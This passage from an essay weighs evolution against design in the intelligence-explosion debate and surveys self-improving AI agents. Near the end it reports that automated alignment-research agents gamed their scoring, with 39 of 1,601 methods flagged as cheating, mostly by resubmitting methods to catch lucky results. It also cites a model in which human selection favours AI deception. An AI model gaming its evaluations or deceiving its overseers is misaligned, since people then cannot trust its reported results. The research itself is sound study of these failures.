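which is exactly the slope at x = 0. In general, a small change alters the score by roughly the slope times the change. The part of the score that all variants share cancels out on average, because the changes go up as often as down, and the slope is left.

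Natural selection does something similar without any calculation. In Price's equation, the average of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. If variation is small and equal in every direction, with variance σ², that covariance is approximately σ² times the slope of reproductive success. The population average therefore moves toward greater reproductive success, and it moves faster when there is more variation. *Information Geometry (Part 16)* (Baez, 2017) states a related result, that the square of the rate at which a population learns information equals the variance of its fitness.

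But with many numbers to adjust, the estimate is very noisy. If m variants each change n numbers at random, the correlation between the estimated direction and the true gradient is roughly √(m ÷ (m + n)), even after subtracting the average score. With 100 variants and a million numbers, the correlation is about 0.01. The step still leads uphill on average, but nearly all of it is random. In practice, evolution strategies do better than this when most of the numbers hardly affect the score.

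Gradient descent is a form of guided search, and selection over small changes is a crude version of it. Neither is design, because both follow the local slope without working out where it leads. A designer, such as the programmer Yudkowsky describes, can make several coordinated changes at once, build one part to work with another that doesn't exist yet, and trace a fault to its source after seeing it once.

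### Evolution as learning

Mutations affect some combinations of traits much more often than others, and evolution can change which combinations these are. In *Intelligent design without a creator?*, the computer scientist Watson (2017) argues from this that evolution may have started blind but has become smarter with experience.

His example is limb length. If the front and hind legs vary independently, an animal can become taller only through separate changes to each pair, and an animal with just one of the changes may be worse off. If the same genes control all four legs, a single mutation makes the animal taller. Past selection may have favoured this shared control because it was useful. If so, selection in later generations has better variants to act on.

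Watson compares this to the way a neural network learns. Training strengthens or weakens connections between artificial neurons in whatever direction increases reward, and selection does the same to connections between genes in whatever direction increases fitness. Neither process requires foresight. In his group's computer models, gene networks evolve the way neural networks learn.

The phrase shows that building blocks help a search when they match what the environment rewards. Suppose that the score counts only complete words, and that the searcher knows where the spaces are. Changing one letter of METHINKS then usually has no effect on the score, and the searcher may have to try all 26⁸ combinations, around 200 billion, to find that word. Someone who substitutes whole words from a dictionary of 10,000, one place at a time, needs at most about 60,000 tests for all six words, as long as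 the dictionary contains them. If the score counts correct letters instead, changing single letters takes at most 729 tests, and substituting whole words would be slower.

This is also the main limit on Watson's argument. A population that has learned to vary its leg lengths together is better prepared for new demands on its height, but not for a new poison. His results come from models, so they show that selection can learn in this way, but not how much of biological evolution depended on it. Still, they weaken the contrast between a nearly fixed evolutionary process and a self-improving AI. If Watson is right, evolution has been slowly improving its own search all along, not only through rare events like the origin of sex.

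### When each method wins

Yudkowsky points out that a human planner would be foolish to make random changes and wait 768 rounds for a 3 percent improvement. One commenter on his essay replied that this might be worth doing if each round used few enough resources. Another thought that reasoning works better when people have the knowledge it requires, and that an evolutionary strategy may be best when they lack that knowledge and can't easily get it.

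Both conditions hold for packing problems, which probably explains why evolutionary programs can rival experts at them. A computer can check in a fraction of a second whether any circles overlap and how large a square they need. The size of the square is a graded score, so the program can build on small improvements. For most numbers of circles, no theory gives the best arrangement. In *There is nothing like "intelligence", only an evolution is going on*, one commenter objected that packing is a special case, in which people have run out of rational ways to improve and brute force works better. The user who had described the record-holding program replied that brute force could not do this, and challenged others to find a better way to pack 400 spheres into a cube.

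In 2007, Yudkowsky judged that evolutionary programs could match people at adjusting a single shape to meet dozens of criteria, but failed at designing anything much larger. Those programs varied their designs blindly. In some recent AI systems, a language model proposes the changes, so selection acts on much better variants.

The cost of a test often determines whether to use blind search or design. Suppose an engineer charges $2,000 to work out a design that succeeds the first time, while blind search would need 10,000 tests. The search is cheaper only if each test costs less than about 20 cents. Testing a simulated circuit may cost far less than that and testing a timber beam far more, so it can make sense to evolve the circuit but calculate the beam's design. If the formula for the beam were unreliable, the engineer would still have to build and break some beams.

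The feedback from a test matters as much as the resources it uses. Gradient descent is usually the best choice when the slopes are available, as they are inside a neural network, because it can then improve every part at once after each test. Selection needs only a score, which can come from a laboratory test or a living animal whose workings nobody understands. When tests show only success or failure and nearly all of them fail, both methods get stuck, and little besides a good model of the problem helps.

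A better designer would therefore gain much more in some fields than in others. Suppose a drug trial takes five years and one promising compound in ten works. A designer with a perfect model of the human body could pick the right compound at the start and avoid nine failed trials. One that only thought a thousand times faster would still have to wait five years for each result.

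## Does an evolved origin count against designed successors?

Slow experiments would hold back even a superhuman designer. Some critics think an intelligence explosion faces a more basic problem, because nobody has ever seen one intelligence design a better one. Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection produced every general intelligence known before AI.
2. Something that has arisen in only one way probably needs that way, or at least that much time.
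3. An intelligence explosion requires intelligent beings to improve intelligence by design.
4. So an intelligence explosion would have no precedent, and we should consider it unlikely.

### Two versions of the objection

The blog post *Explaining intelligence* responds to Michael Anissimov, a writer on the Singularity who expected a superhuman intelligence to solve all our scientific problems. It argues that Anissimov assumed innovation depends on intelligence alone, whereas natural selection, the most successful innovator on the planet, has no intelligence at all. It suggests that we could "cut out the AI" and get innovation from evolution directly, as markets already do by filtering out bad companies and products. On this view, if the Singularity means anything, it means that technology will keep accelerating in some areas, as it has for almost two centuries.

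This is a good answer to Anissimov, but it doesn't show that more intelligence would add little. Natural selection may have the largest output of any innovator, but it has had almost four billion years and every living thing to work with, so it could still be very slow. The market example also works against the blogger, who admits that companies don't breed and that people design the new ones. Markets select among variants that intelligent people have already thought about, and there would be very little to select from without those people.

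In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Kruel concedes that intelligence has several advantages over evolution. It has goals, thinks ahead, experiments deliberately, borrows other people's solutions and can reach a good design even if every intermediate step would be worse than the starting point. But he thinks these advantages disappear with "unknown unknowns", the things people don't know they are missing. He says intelligence and evolution both rely on "dumb luck" to find these, and he expects any dramatic improvement in intelligence to depend on such discoveries.

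Kruel compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reaches farther, but the next discovery may also be farther away than the last. An intelligence explosion would require the light's reach to grow much faster than the distance to the next discovery. Kruel sees no reason to assume this, and he doubts that the evidence justifies putting the probability of an explosion above 1 percent.

Several readers of Kruel's essay objected to "dumb luck". One pointed out that a patient person can calculate a distant digit of pi by a slow method, while an intelligent one looks for a quicker method, so calling both lucky hides the difference between them. Another argued that innovation increases with the number of scientists, their ability and the time they have to think. The effects of number and time are weak evidence against luck, because buying more lottery tickets also produces more wins.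 But if more able scientists discover more than an equal number of less able colleagues with as much time to think, luck can't be the whole explanation.

A third reader thought returns were clearly diminishing. Some universities now have more scientists than existed at any point in the nineteenth century, the reader argued, but ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations have not become correspondingly common. That supports Kruel's worry about distances, whether or not the discoveries depend on luck.

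### What the missing precedent shows

Natural selection produced every general intelligence known before AI. For nearly all of Earth's history, though, it was the only process that could have produced one, since no other process was making anything even as complicated as a worm.

How much a missing precedent counts against an idea depends on how likely we would be to have seen one if the idea were right. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that designed minds can or can't improve on themselves. If they can, let there be a 5 percent chance that it would have happened by now. By Bayes' theorem, the fact that it hasn't happened lowers the probability only slightly:

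(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

If there had been a 50 percent chance of seeing it by now, the probability would fall to a third. Failed attempts are therefore much stronger evidence than centuries in which nobody tried. AI researchers have had some failures, and Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was one of many that proved too optimistic. But researchers have had computers for only about eighty years, and for most of that time the machines were far too weak for the task.

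Kruel himself inferred too much from the lack of a precedent. In 2011 he asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. Six years later DeepMind's AlphaZero did so by playing millions of games against itself.

A commenter on MacLeod's *Digital Evolution* (2009), where the blogger first tried out the argument about innovation, noted that evolution has produced only one species with human-level intelligence but many less intelligent ones that kill humans. Selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, and human intelligence was at most one of the things that helped. The time evolution took to produce it is therefore a poor measure of how long a process aimed at intelligence would take.

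### Did flight have to evolve?

The claim that an ability can arise only the way it first did is easier to test outside AI. Until people built aircraft, only evolved animals could fly under their own power. George Cayley flew a model glider in 1804 and the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, whereas birds took many millions of years to evolve. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, imagines a sceptic of the late 1800s who wrongly concludes that engineers would have to copy evolution, adjusting their blueprints after each generation of crashed machines.

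Kokotajlo collected figures on engines' power-to-weight ratios and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He infers that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not in which decade. With a much more powerful engine, even a clumsy design would have flown. Engineers also didn't have to understand birds fully. Early aeroplanes flew even though they could not soar like a buzzard or take off from a branch, and used far more energy than birds.

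But flight may not be typical. People remember it partly because it worked. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like to see other cases investigated. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, planned to compare evolved and engineered solutions to problems such as producing light, detecting sound, sticking to surfaces and storing energy. One of its questions was how long engineers take to match evolution's best design and then to double its performance. The answers would test the objection better than flight alone can.

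Aircraft engineers also had birds to study, whereas nobody has a mind better than the best human one to study. The difference is real but limited, because aircraft soon went well beyond birds and now carry hundreds of people across oceans at 900 kilometres an hour.

Kruel uses flight to argue the other side. In his view, artificial flight has never been clearly superior to natural flight overall. He says that even if someone gave us the design for a perfect artificial dragonfly, missing only the flight system, we couldn't build one that outcompeted real dragonflies by flying better. He also compares a harpy eagle, which can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, with a Boeing 747 freighter, whose maximum take-off weight is almost double its empty weight. He admits that the aircraft does better on this measure, but points out that the eagle can snatch its cargo from a mountainside.

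One reader replied that comparing large and small flyers is misleading. A muscle's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows with the square of an animal's length, while weight grows with the cube. An ant enlarged a thousandfold in length would be a million times stronger but a billion times heavier. Even if the original ant could lift twenty times its own weight, the giant could support only about 2 percent of its own. Lift depends on wing area, so a larger flyer also has less wing per kilogram. The 747 therefore carries nearly its own weight in fuel and cargo despite being at a serious disadvantage because of its size.

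This reply works better for the eagle than for the dragonfly, because the dragonfly is agile without being large, and matching that agility at the same size is a hard engineering problem.

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) uses measurements instead of such impressions. One measure is the distance a flyer can travel per joule of energy, multiplied by its total weight in kilograms. Another is distance per joule alone, which favours small flyers.

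| Flyer | Kilogram-metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

The Zephyr, an unmanned solar plane that AI Impacts added in 2022, appears to beat the albatross by a factor of 50. But AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the distance the plane covered in 26 days by the energy in a single battery charge:

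56,000 km ÷ (24 kg × 435 watt-hours per kg) ≈ 1,490 metres per kilojoule

The sun recharged the batteries along the way. If the plane used one full charge a night, its score falls to about 4.3 kilogram-metres per joule, only twice the albatross's. Even that leaves out the solar power it used directly during the day. (The albatross also gets free energy from the wind, which its score leaves out.)

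Excluding the Zephyr solar plane, the comparison puts the albatross at between 1.7 and 7.7 times the efficiency of the 747. Before the Zephyr was added, Katja Grace of AI Impacts wrote in *flights of wonder* that evolution had "mostly won". She noted that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry.

So Kruel is largely right about the quality of evolved flight. But the objection also depends on how long good designs take to produce, and the history of aircraft is evidence against it there. Between the Wright Flyer in 1903 and the 747-400 in the late 1980s, efficiency rose about fifteenfold, even though airlines also wanted speed, comfort and room for luggage. Flight does suggest that designed minds could overtake evolved ones in some respects long before they match them in others.

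Kruel also infers evolution's speed from the quality of its products when he cites altruism as evidence that intelligence isn't many levels above evolution. Selection can produce altruism simply. A gene that makes animals help their relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. We can't tell from the result, however impressive, how many generations selection needed.

### Improvement without foresight

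The objection also assumes that an intelligence explosion would have to come from design. One reader of Kruel's essay questioned this, arguing that evolution reached human intelligence by trial and error, without advance knowledge of any "unknown unknowns", and that people or machines could use the same method faster. The blogger likewise thought people could probably evolve an intelligent program, starting from billions of lines of random code.

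At one generation an hour, simulating the roughly 240,000 generations since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would take 27 years instead of about six million. But each biological generation tested thousands of individuals over whole lifetimes in a real environment, and fitting a generation into an hour would require enormous computing power or much simpler tests.

The objection also relies on two meanings of "design". In the narrow sense, design means working out a solution before testing it. An intelligence explosion doesn't require that, because each generation of machines could help build a better one by running good experiments. In the broad sense, design means whatever engineers do, which includes plenty of trial and error, so it differs from evolution only in degree. An explosion seems unprecedented only if "design" has the narrow meaning, and seems to require design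 only if the word has the broad one.

Erden denies that an AI-driven Singularity would be a new kind of event. He says evolution and technology have both accelerated by reusing what already worked. For evolution, he points to the first cells 3.5 to 4 billion years ago, complex cells 2 to 2.5 billion years ago, multicellular life about a billion years ago, vertebrates 500 million years ago and the genus *Homo* about 3 million years ago. Technologies likewise recombine into new ones, and better technology helps people gain the knowledge to build more.

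The dates are weak evidence for acceleration, because people chose the landmarks in hindsight and picked more of them close to themselves. A list of landmarks leading to modern beetles might show a different pattern. The account of reuse is more convincing, but past growth could continue without becoming explosive. The blogger also expects technological change to keep accelerating, and sees this as a reason to doubt the dramatic version of the Singularity.

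### Brains as an unprecedented event

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008) applies the objection to an earlier case. Two observers have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans, but have somehow never seen intelligence, even their own. The Believer predicts that brains and language will produce complex machines about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic would grant a speedup of perhaps 50 percent.

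The Skeptic's arguments sound reasonable. Animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the sort. The best thing hominids have made is a handaxe, which hardly compares with a dividing cell. Hominids have no ribosomes, which cells use to build proteins, so it is hard to see how they could manufacture anything complicated. And testing whether a change is an improvement takes millions of real-world trials.

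Even the Believer is too cautious. Trying to sound as bold as possible, he predicts that in a billion years brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade.

When a reader asked how this was not a surface analogy, Yudkowsky replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He wanted to counter "absurdity bias", the tendency to dismiss a prediction because it sounds ridiculous. Another reader thought the dialogue showed that radical change was possible, but not that it was probable.

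That seems right, since Yudkowsky chose a case in which he already knew that the Skeptic would lose. Someone who always expected the future to resemble the past would have been right for almost all of the last four billion years. That expectation fails when a new process for producing designs appears. The Believer has only one earlier example, the first molecule that could copy itself. Brains are the second, and two examples are too few to show how often such processes appear or whether AI will be the next.

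The dialogue therefore weakens the objection without answering it. It shows that a missing precedent can't settle the matter, but a believer in the intelligence explosion still has to explain what AI would do differently. The Believer does explain what brains do differently. He says they use abstraction, so testing a few designs tells them about many others they haven't tried. The Skeptic finds this absurd and asks whether it works by clairvoyance. He wrongly assumes that every design needs its own set of tests, when human designers can rule out most designs without building them.

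### The reply cuts both ways

The reply to the objection is that organisms use selection mainly as a fallback. If thinking follows the same pattern, selection is one method available to an intelligent being rather than the essence of intelligence. An engineer who calculates the depth of a beam is thinking just as much as one who breaks a dozen beams to find it. In that case, the human brain's origin in selection gives little reason to expect that every later mind must be produced the same way.

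But the reply also implies that designers will still need trial and error wherever they lack a ready-made solution. They lack one for a mind better than any existing one, since by definition nobody has built it before. This applies to every step of Chalmers's chain. When M1 designs M2, it can draw on everything people learned while building M1, but that knowledge produced only M1. M2 faces the same difficulty in designing M3, as does each later designer, however intelligent.

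Anyone who answers the objection with this reply must therefore accept much of Kruel's argument. He suggested that improving intelligence, if anything does, should require unforeseen discoveries, and the reply gives no reason to disagree. If the reply is right, an AI improving itself would probably make fast progress on familiar engineering problems and then have to experiment.

But this doesn't make the experiments blind. Kruel distinguishes discovering unknown unknowns from goal-directed improvement "within known conceptual bounds", and a new mind could involve a great deal of goal-directed improvement. Its designer might already know how to remove a common error, use less memory or run the same program on faster chips. Even when the designer doesn't know the answer, they may have good information about where to look, much as signals guide growing blood vessels.

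### The cost and guidance of trials

If some trial and error is unavoidable, the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how costly each trial is and how well the designer can guide it. In the simplest case, the time needed for one improvement is

(number of trials × time per trial) ÷ trials run at once

A thousand week-long trials, run a hundred at a time, would take ten weeks. Better guidance reduces the number of trials needed, while more computers or laboratories allow more of them to run at once.

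The same approach makes Kruel's searchlight more precise. Suppose each improvement would take *h* times as many trials as the last if the designer stayed the same, but a better designer cuts that number by a factor of *g*. If nothing else changes, each step takes *h* ÷ *g* times as long as the one before. If the first step takes a year, *h* = 2 and *g* = 4 would make each step half as long as the one before, and the whole series would take less than two years. With *h* = 3 and *g* = 2, the tenth step alone would take 38 years.

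Kruel was therefore too demanding when he said that the light must reach *much* farther each time, because *g* only has to stay slightly above *h*. But he was right that nobody can simply assume it does, and we can't infer either number from the fact that human intelligence evolved.

Some trials, such as drug trials, also have a minimum length. If each step includes a three-month trial, ten steps will take at least two and a half years. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, doubts that papers, manuals and diagrams contain enough information for an AI to invent things that work the first time, because experimental science and hardware engineering need experiments. A chess program can practise against itself, but in Kruel's example, a simulated human mind that wanted to become good at seduction would have to wait for real people to react.

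Designers can sometimes replace an experiment with a calculation, but calculations can take too long. A reader of Kruel's essay pointed out that laying out a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. There are 181,440 possible routes through 10 cities and about 6 × 10¹⁶ through 20. Good methods don't check them all, but every known method that guarantees the best route can become impractically slow as the number of cities grows. If self-improvement mostly involves problems like this, its returns might soon diminish. The reader accepted that the cases engineers meet may be much easier than the worst ones, and another reader replied that hardware and software had improved quickly anyway. Engineers also rarely need the best possible circuit, and a nearly optimal one is usually far easier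 to find.

The Wright brothers combined calculation and experiment. According to *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, they studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift, tested and refined these in wind tunnels, and built new gliders based on the results. Their models were too crude to give them an aeroplane at the first attempt, but wind tunnels let them test wings without risking a pilot's life in a glider, and a bad wing wasted only a little time and material.

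## How AI systems are improved in practice

Much like the Wright brothers, AI researchers calculate what they can and test the rest. The objection had no second source of intelligence to compare with natural selection, and their results now supply one. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, about eighty years after the first computers.

AI is only a partly independent case, though, because most of these systems are built on language models, which learn mainly from text that people wrote. Evolved brains and centuries of culture therefore supplied much of what the models learned. Even so, AI developed faster and by a different route than a new kind of mind should, according to the objection.

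### Is a trained model a product of selection?

A neural network begins as a large set of random numbers, which gradient descent adjusts step by step. The process changes a single network, which does not compete with others or reproduce.

Researchers try different data, network designs and training settings, abandon most of them and reuse what works. Other laboratories copy and modify the successful recipes. This selection among recipes is closer to a Darwinian process than training itself, in which an error signal shapes the model. The variants are still far from blind, because researchers have reasons for what they try.

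Erden thinks selection also happens within a training run. A modern network has many more adjustable numbers than its task requires, so its random starting values contain a huge variety of patterns. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the rest, until only useful ones remain. On this view, training is a single round of very strong selection on the initial variation, because gradient descent cannot add new variants later.

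Erden uses this to explain why a network that learns one task and then another often loses the ability to do the first, even though it can learn both if engineers mix the examples. In his account, the network has to learn the new task by taking over patterns that already serve the old one. An immune system can instead respond to a new infection by producing new variants where it needs them.

Calling gradient descent "selection" stretches the word considerably, because selection picks from values that already exist, whereas gradient descent calculates new ones. In the earlier example with a single number, the search starts at 0 and moves towards 3, although 3 was not among the initial values. Only a definition of selection as broad as Price's would cover this process.

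The loss of old skills is also less inevitable than Erden suggests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents retrain small language models to remove faults such as flattery and deception. The methods they kept caused no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, partly because they rejected every method that did cause one. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old skills, but selecting among methods made up for this.

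Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards, is a better candidate for selection within training. Erden cites a proof that one form of it, in the limit of very small steps, follows the equations biologists use for competing types in a population. When a language model learns mathematics this way, it writes several solutions to a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. The checker selects among varied solutions, but they come from a model that can already do a good deal of mathematics.

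### Language models that propose changes

People tried to build self-improving programs long before language models existed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe two early ideas that failed in opposite ways. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb but relied on its user to find and remove the bad ones. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such a machine would improve purely by design, but finding these proofs is so hard that the idea has remained impractical.

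Older programs also had to search through low-level code or raw connection strengths, where almost no change is useful. Ren and colleagues think language models removed much of this difficulty because they can suggest changes with a reasonable chance of working. Current systems therefore don't require the proof. A language model proposes a change, a test scores it, and the system keeps the changes that score well.

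**AlphaEvolve**, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies this to programs that solve a particular problem:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
3. The language model writes a change to the code.
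4. The system runs the new program and scores it.
5. Promising versions go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1 percent. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, this was a small case of an AI improving the process that produces it. DeepMind tested which parts of the system mattered and found that results got worse when it removed the evolutionary loop or used only a small language model to write the changes.

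**The Darwin Gödel Machine** (DGM), also from 2025, applies the method to the program that proposes the changes. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it instructions and tools. In each round, the DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents and examines where it failed. The parent then edits its own code, but the language model stays the same. The DGM tests the edited version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it works.

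The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. In 80 rounds, it raised its score on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, from 14 to 38 percent. On the full benchmark, most of which it had not practised on, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at the test should also get better at improving itself. This wouldn't apply to an agent that wrote poetry, because writing better poems wouldn't improve its ability to edit code.

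### Changing the improver

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove this limit. The original DGM uses a fixed, human-written procedure to decide what an agent should change about itself. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that proposes improvements, and it can rewrite both. On coding, the hyperagent did about as well as the DGM, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark.

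The more informative experiments used two other tasks: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. Zhang and colleagues ran each version of the system for 100 rounds and repeated everything five times. The table gives median scores on test tasks. The maximum score for predicting acceptance is 1.

| System | Predicting acceptance | Training the robot |
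|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros make the contrast look larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero on the papers because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the later gain came from learning the format. Results varied a lot between runs, and without the archive the confidence interval for the paper task ran from 0 to 0.56. Even so, the full system did significantly better than either reduced version on both tasks.

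The difference between the hyperagents and the adapted DGM, however, was not statistically significant. Letting the system rewrite its own improver worked about as well as a few adjustments by human engineers. One visible difference appeared on the robot task, where the agents had practised on walking but were tested on getting the robot's body as high as possible. The hyperagents nearly always had the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often had it just stand tall.

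The archive's contribution is also hard to isolate. In the version without an archive, every new agent replaced its predecessor, whether or not it was better. The test therefore removed both the store of varied older agents and the ordinary practice of returning to the best version so far. Testing a system that kept only its best agent would have separated the two effects.

Theory gives a reason to expect the variety to matter. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. In this model, a design's long-run success depends less on its own score than on how well its descendants do. Suppose one design gets four copies, but its descendants get only one each. Another gets one copy, but its descendants get two each. After four generations, the first line has 4 ×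 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 members and the second has 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A system that always kept only the top scorer would have discarded the second line, even though it does better in the long run.

Harris also finds that average fitness need not rise in such a process, because an AI could keep designing worse successors. Average fitness does reach the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself. An archive provides similar protection, since it keeps the earlier version when a redesign turns out worse.

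### Did the improver really improve?

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether the system had got better at making improvements, since a better final agent doesn't prove that it had. They took hyperagents that had practised on the paper and robot tasks and set them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that proposes improvements and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

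The original improver had a median score of 0, while the practised one reached 0.63. Transferring only the improver, without the agent that had done the earlier tasks, still gave 0.62, whereas transferring only the task agent gave 0.10. Most of what transferred was therefore skill at making improvements. Among other things, the hyperagents had written code to track scores across versions and built a memory to record why changes had worked or failed.

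This is good evidence that a system can improve its own search, which Yudkowsky thought would set AI apart from evolution. But the advantage shrank in a longer experiment. After 200 rounds, with the improver free to change again, practised hyperagents reached 0.64 and fresh ones 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Practice mostly saved rounds, and there is little sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model, the tasks and the rules for testing and choosing parents stayed fixed in these experiments.

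The memory also partly shows how much the system could foresee. In one run, one agent judged 63 percent of papers correctly but rejected too many, while another was more balanced but slightly less accurate. The hyperagent noted that it should combine the first agent's strictness with the second's balance. This was a sensible plan, which random mutation would not have followed. A later version's accuracy nevertheless fell to 52 percent because it accepted nearly every paper. The hyperagent recorded that it had overcorrected and wrote stricter rules for rejection.

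Software can also vary in ways that organisms can't. In the DGM, as in a family tree, what one branch discovers stays in that branch. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) see no reason to copy this from biology, and let agents from different branches read each other's code changes and records of failure. Their system's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 71 percent. A version modelled on the DGM reached 56.7 percent with the same number of agents. The best open system designed by human engineers had scored 71.8 percent.

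Part of the rise from 20 to 71 percent came from a stronger language model that Weng and colleagues swapped in for the last third of the run. The comparison with the DGM-style system is fairer because that system made the same switch. Sharing discoveries among these agents seems to work somewhat like sexual recombination of genes, except that an agent can read why a change worked before adopting it.

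### Better ideas or more attempts?

A system that proposes and tests ideas can improve by generating better ideas or by trying more of them and choosing well. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) measures these effects separately. The researchers trained a language model to draft, improve, repair and combine machine-learning programs, then compared it with the same model without this training, using the same search procedure for both. On a benchmark made from machine-learning competitions, where programs can win medals as human contestants do, the average medal rate rose from 39.39 to 60.61 percent because the trained model's suggestions were better. A stronger search procedure then raised the trained model's rate to 71.21 percent. On a different set of scientific tasks, training the model raised the share of results that matched the state of the art from 50 to 70 percent, and improving the search with the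 model held fixed raised it from 20 to 50 percent.

Chen and colleagues compared people with "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as intended. Five agents at a time worked on one fault in a small language model, such as flattery, deception or giving in to harmful requests. They started with a survey of earlier research. Then, for up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly chose a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour and posted the result for the others to see.

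The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this improvement across three to five tests, which is zero if the score on any test fails to improve. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

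For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. It also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on larger models.

This result says less about ideas than it seems to. The human researchers had one attempt and could not see how it turned out, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If each attempt had only a 1 percent chance of beating the best human idea, the chance that at least one of 150 would do so is

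1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78 percent

In effect, the study compared human foresight alone with machine foresight plus extensive testing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

Two further findings suggest that the testing mattered a lot. The agents started from a human researcher's idea in 30 fresh runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so the quality of the initial idea made little difference once the agents could revise it. The agents also did not search widely. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods belonged to one family, which the existing literature favours, and scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7 percent of the gap instead of 29.4 percent. That was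 a single run on one fault, but it suggests that the agents were making informed changes to known methods.

Selection favours whatever raises the score, including luck. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a better result through random variation. Harris's model predicts a related problem when people do the selecting. If deceiving them helps an AI to spread, evolution favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests using objective criteria instead of human judgement, but some agents tried to game the objective tests that Chen and colleagues used.

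One of their experiments comes close to what is unprecedented according to the objection. A model called Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable on a general index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. The slightly weaker model therefore substantially improved the stronger model's behaviour, but not its intelligence.

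### Judging an idea before testing it

Choosing well among untested ideas would save a designer many trials. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI systems do this for research on AI safety. A language model wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored at least two points higher out of five and the researcher felt strongly confident. An AI system then had to say which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

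The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on about 55 of the 92 pairs, or 60 percent, while guessing would get 46 right on average. Baig and colleagues put agreement among human researchers at 77 percent. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Almost all the models were statistically hard to tell from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at carrying out long practical tasks.

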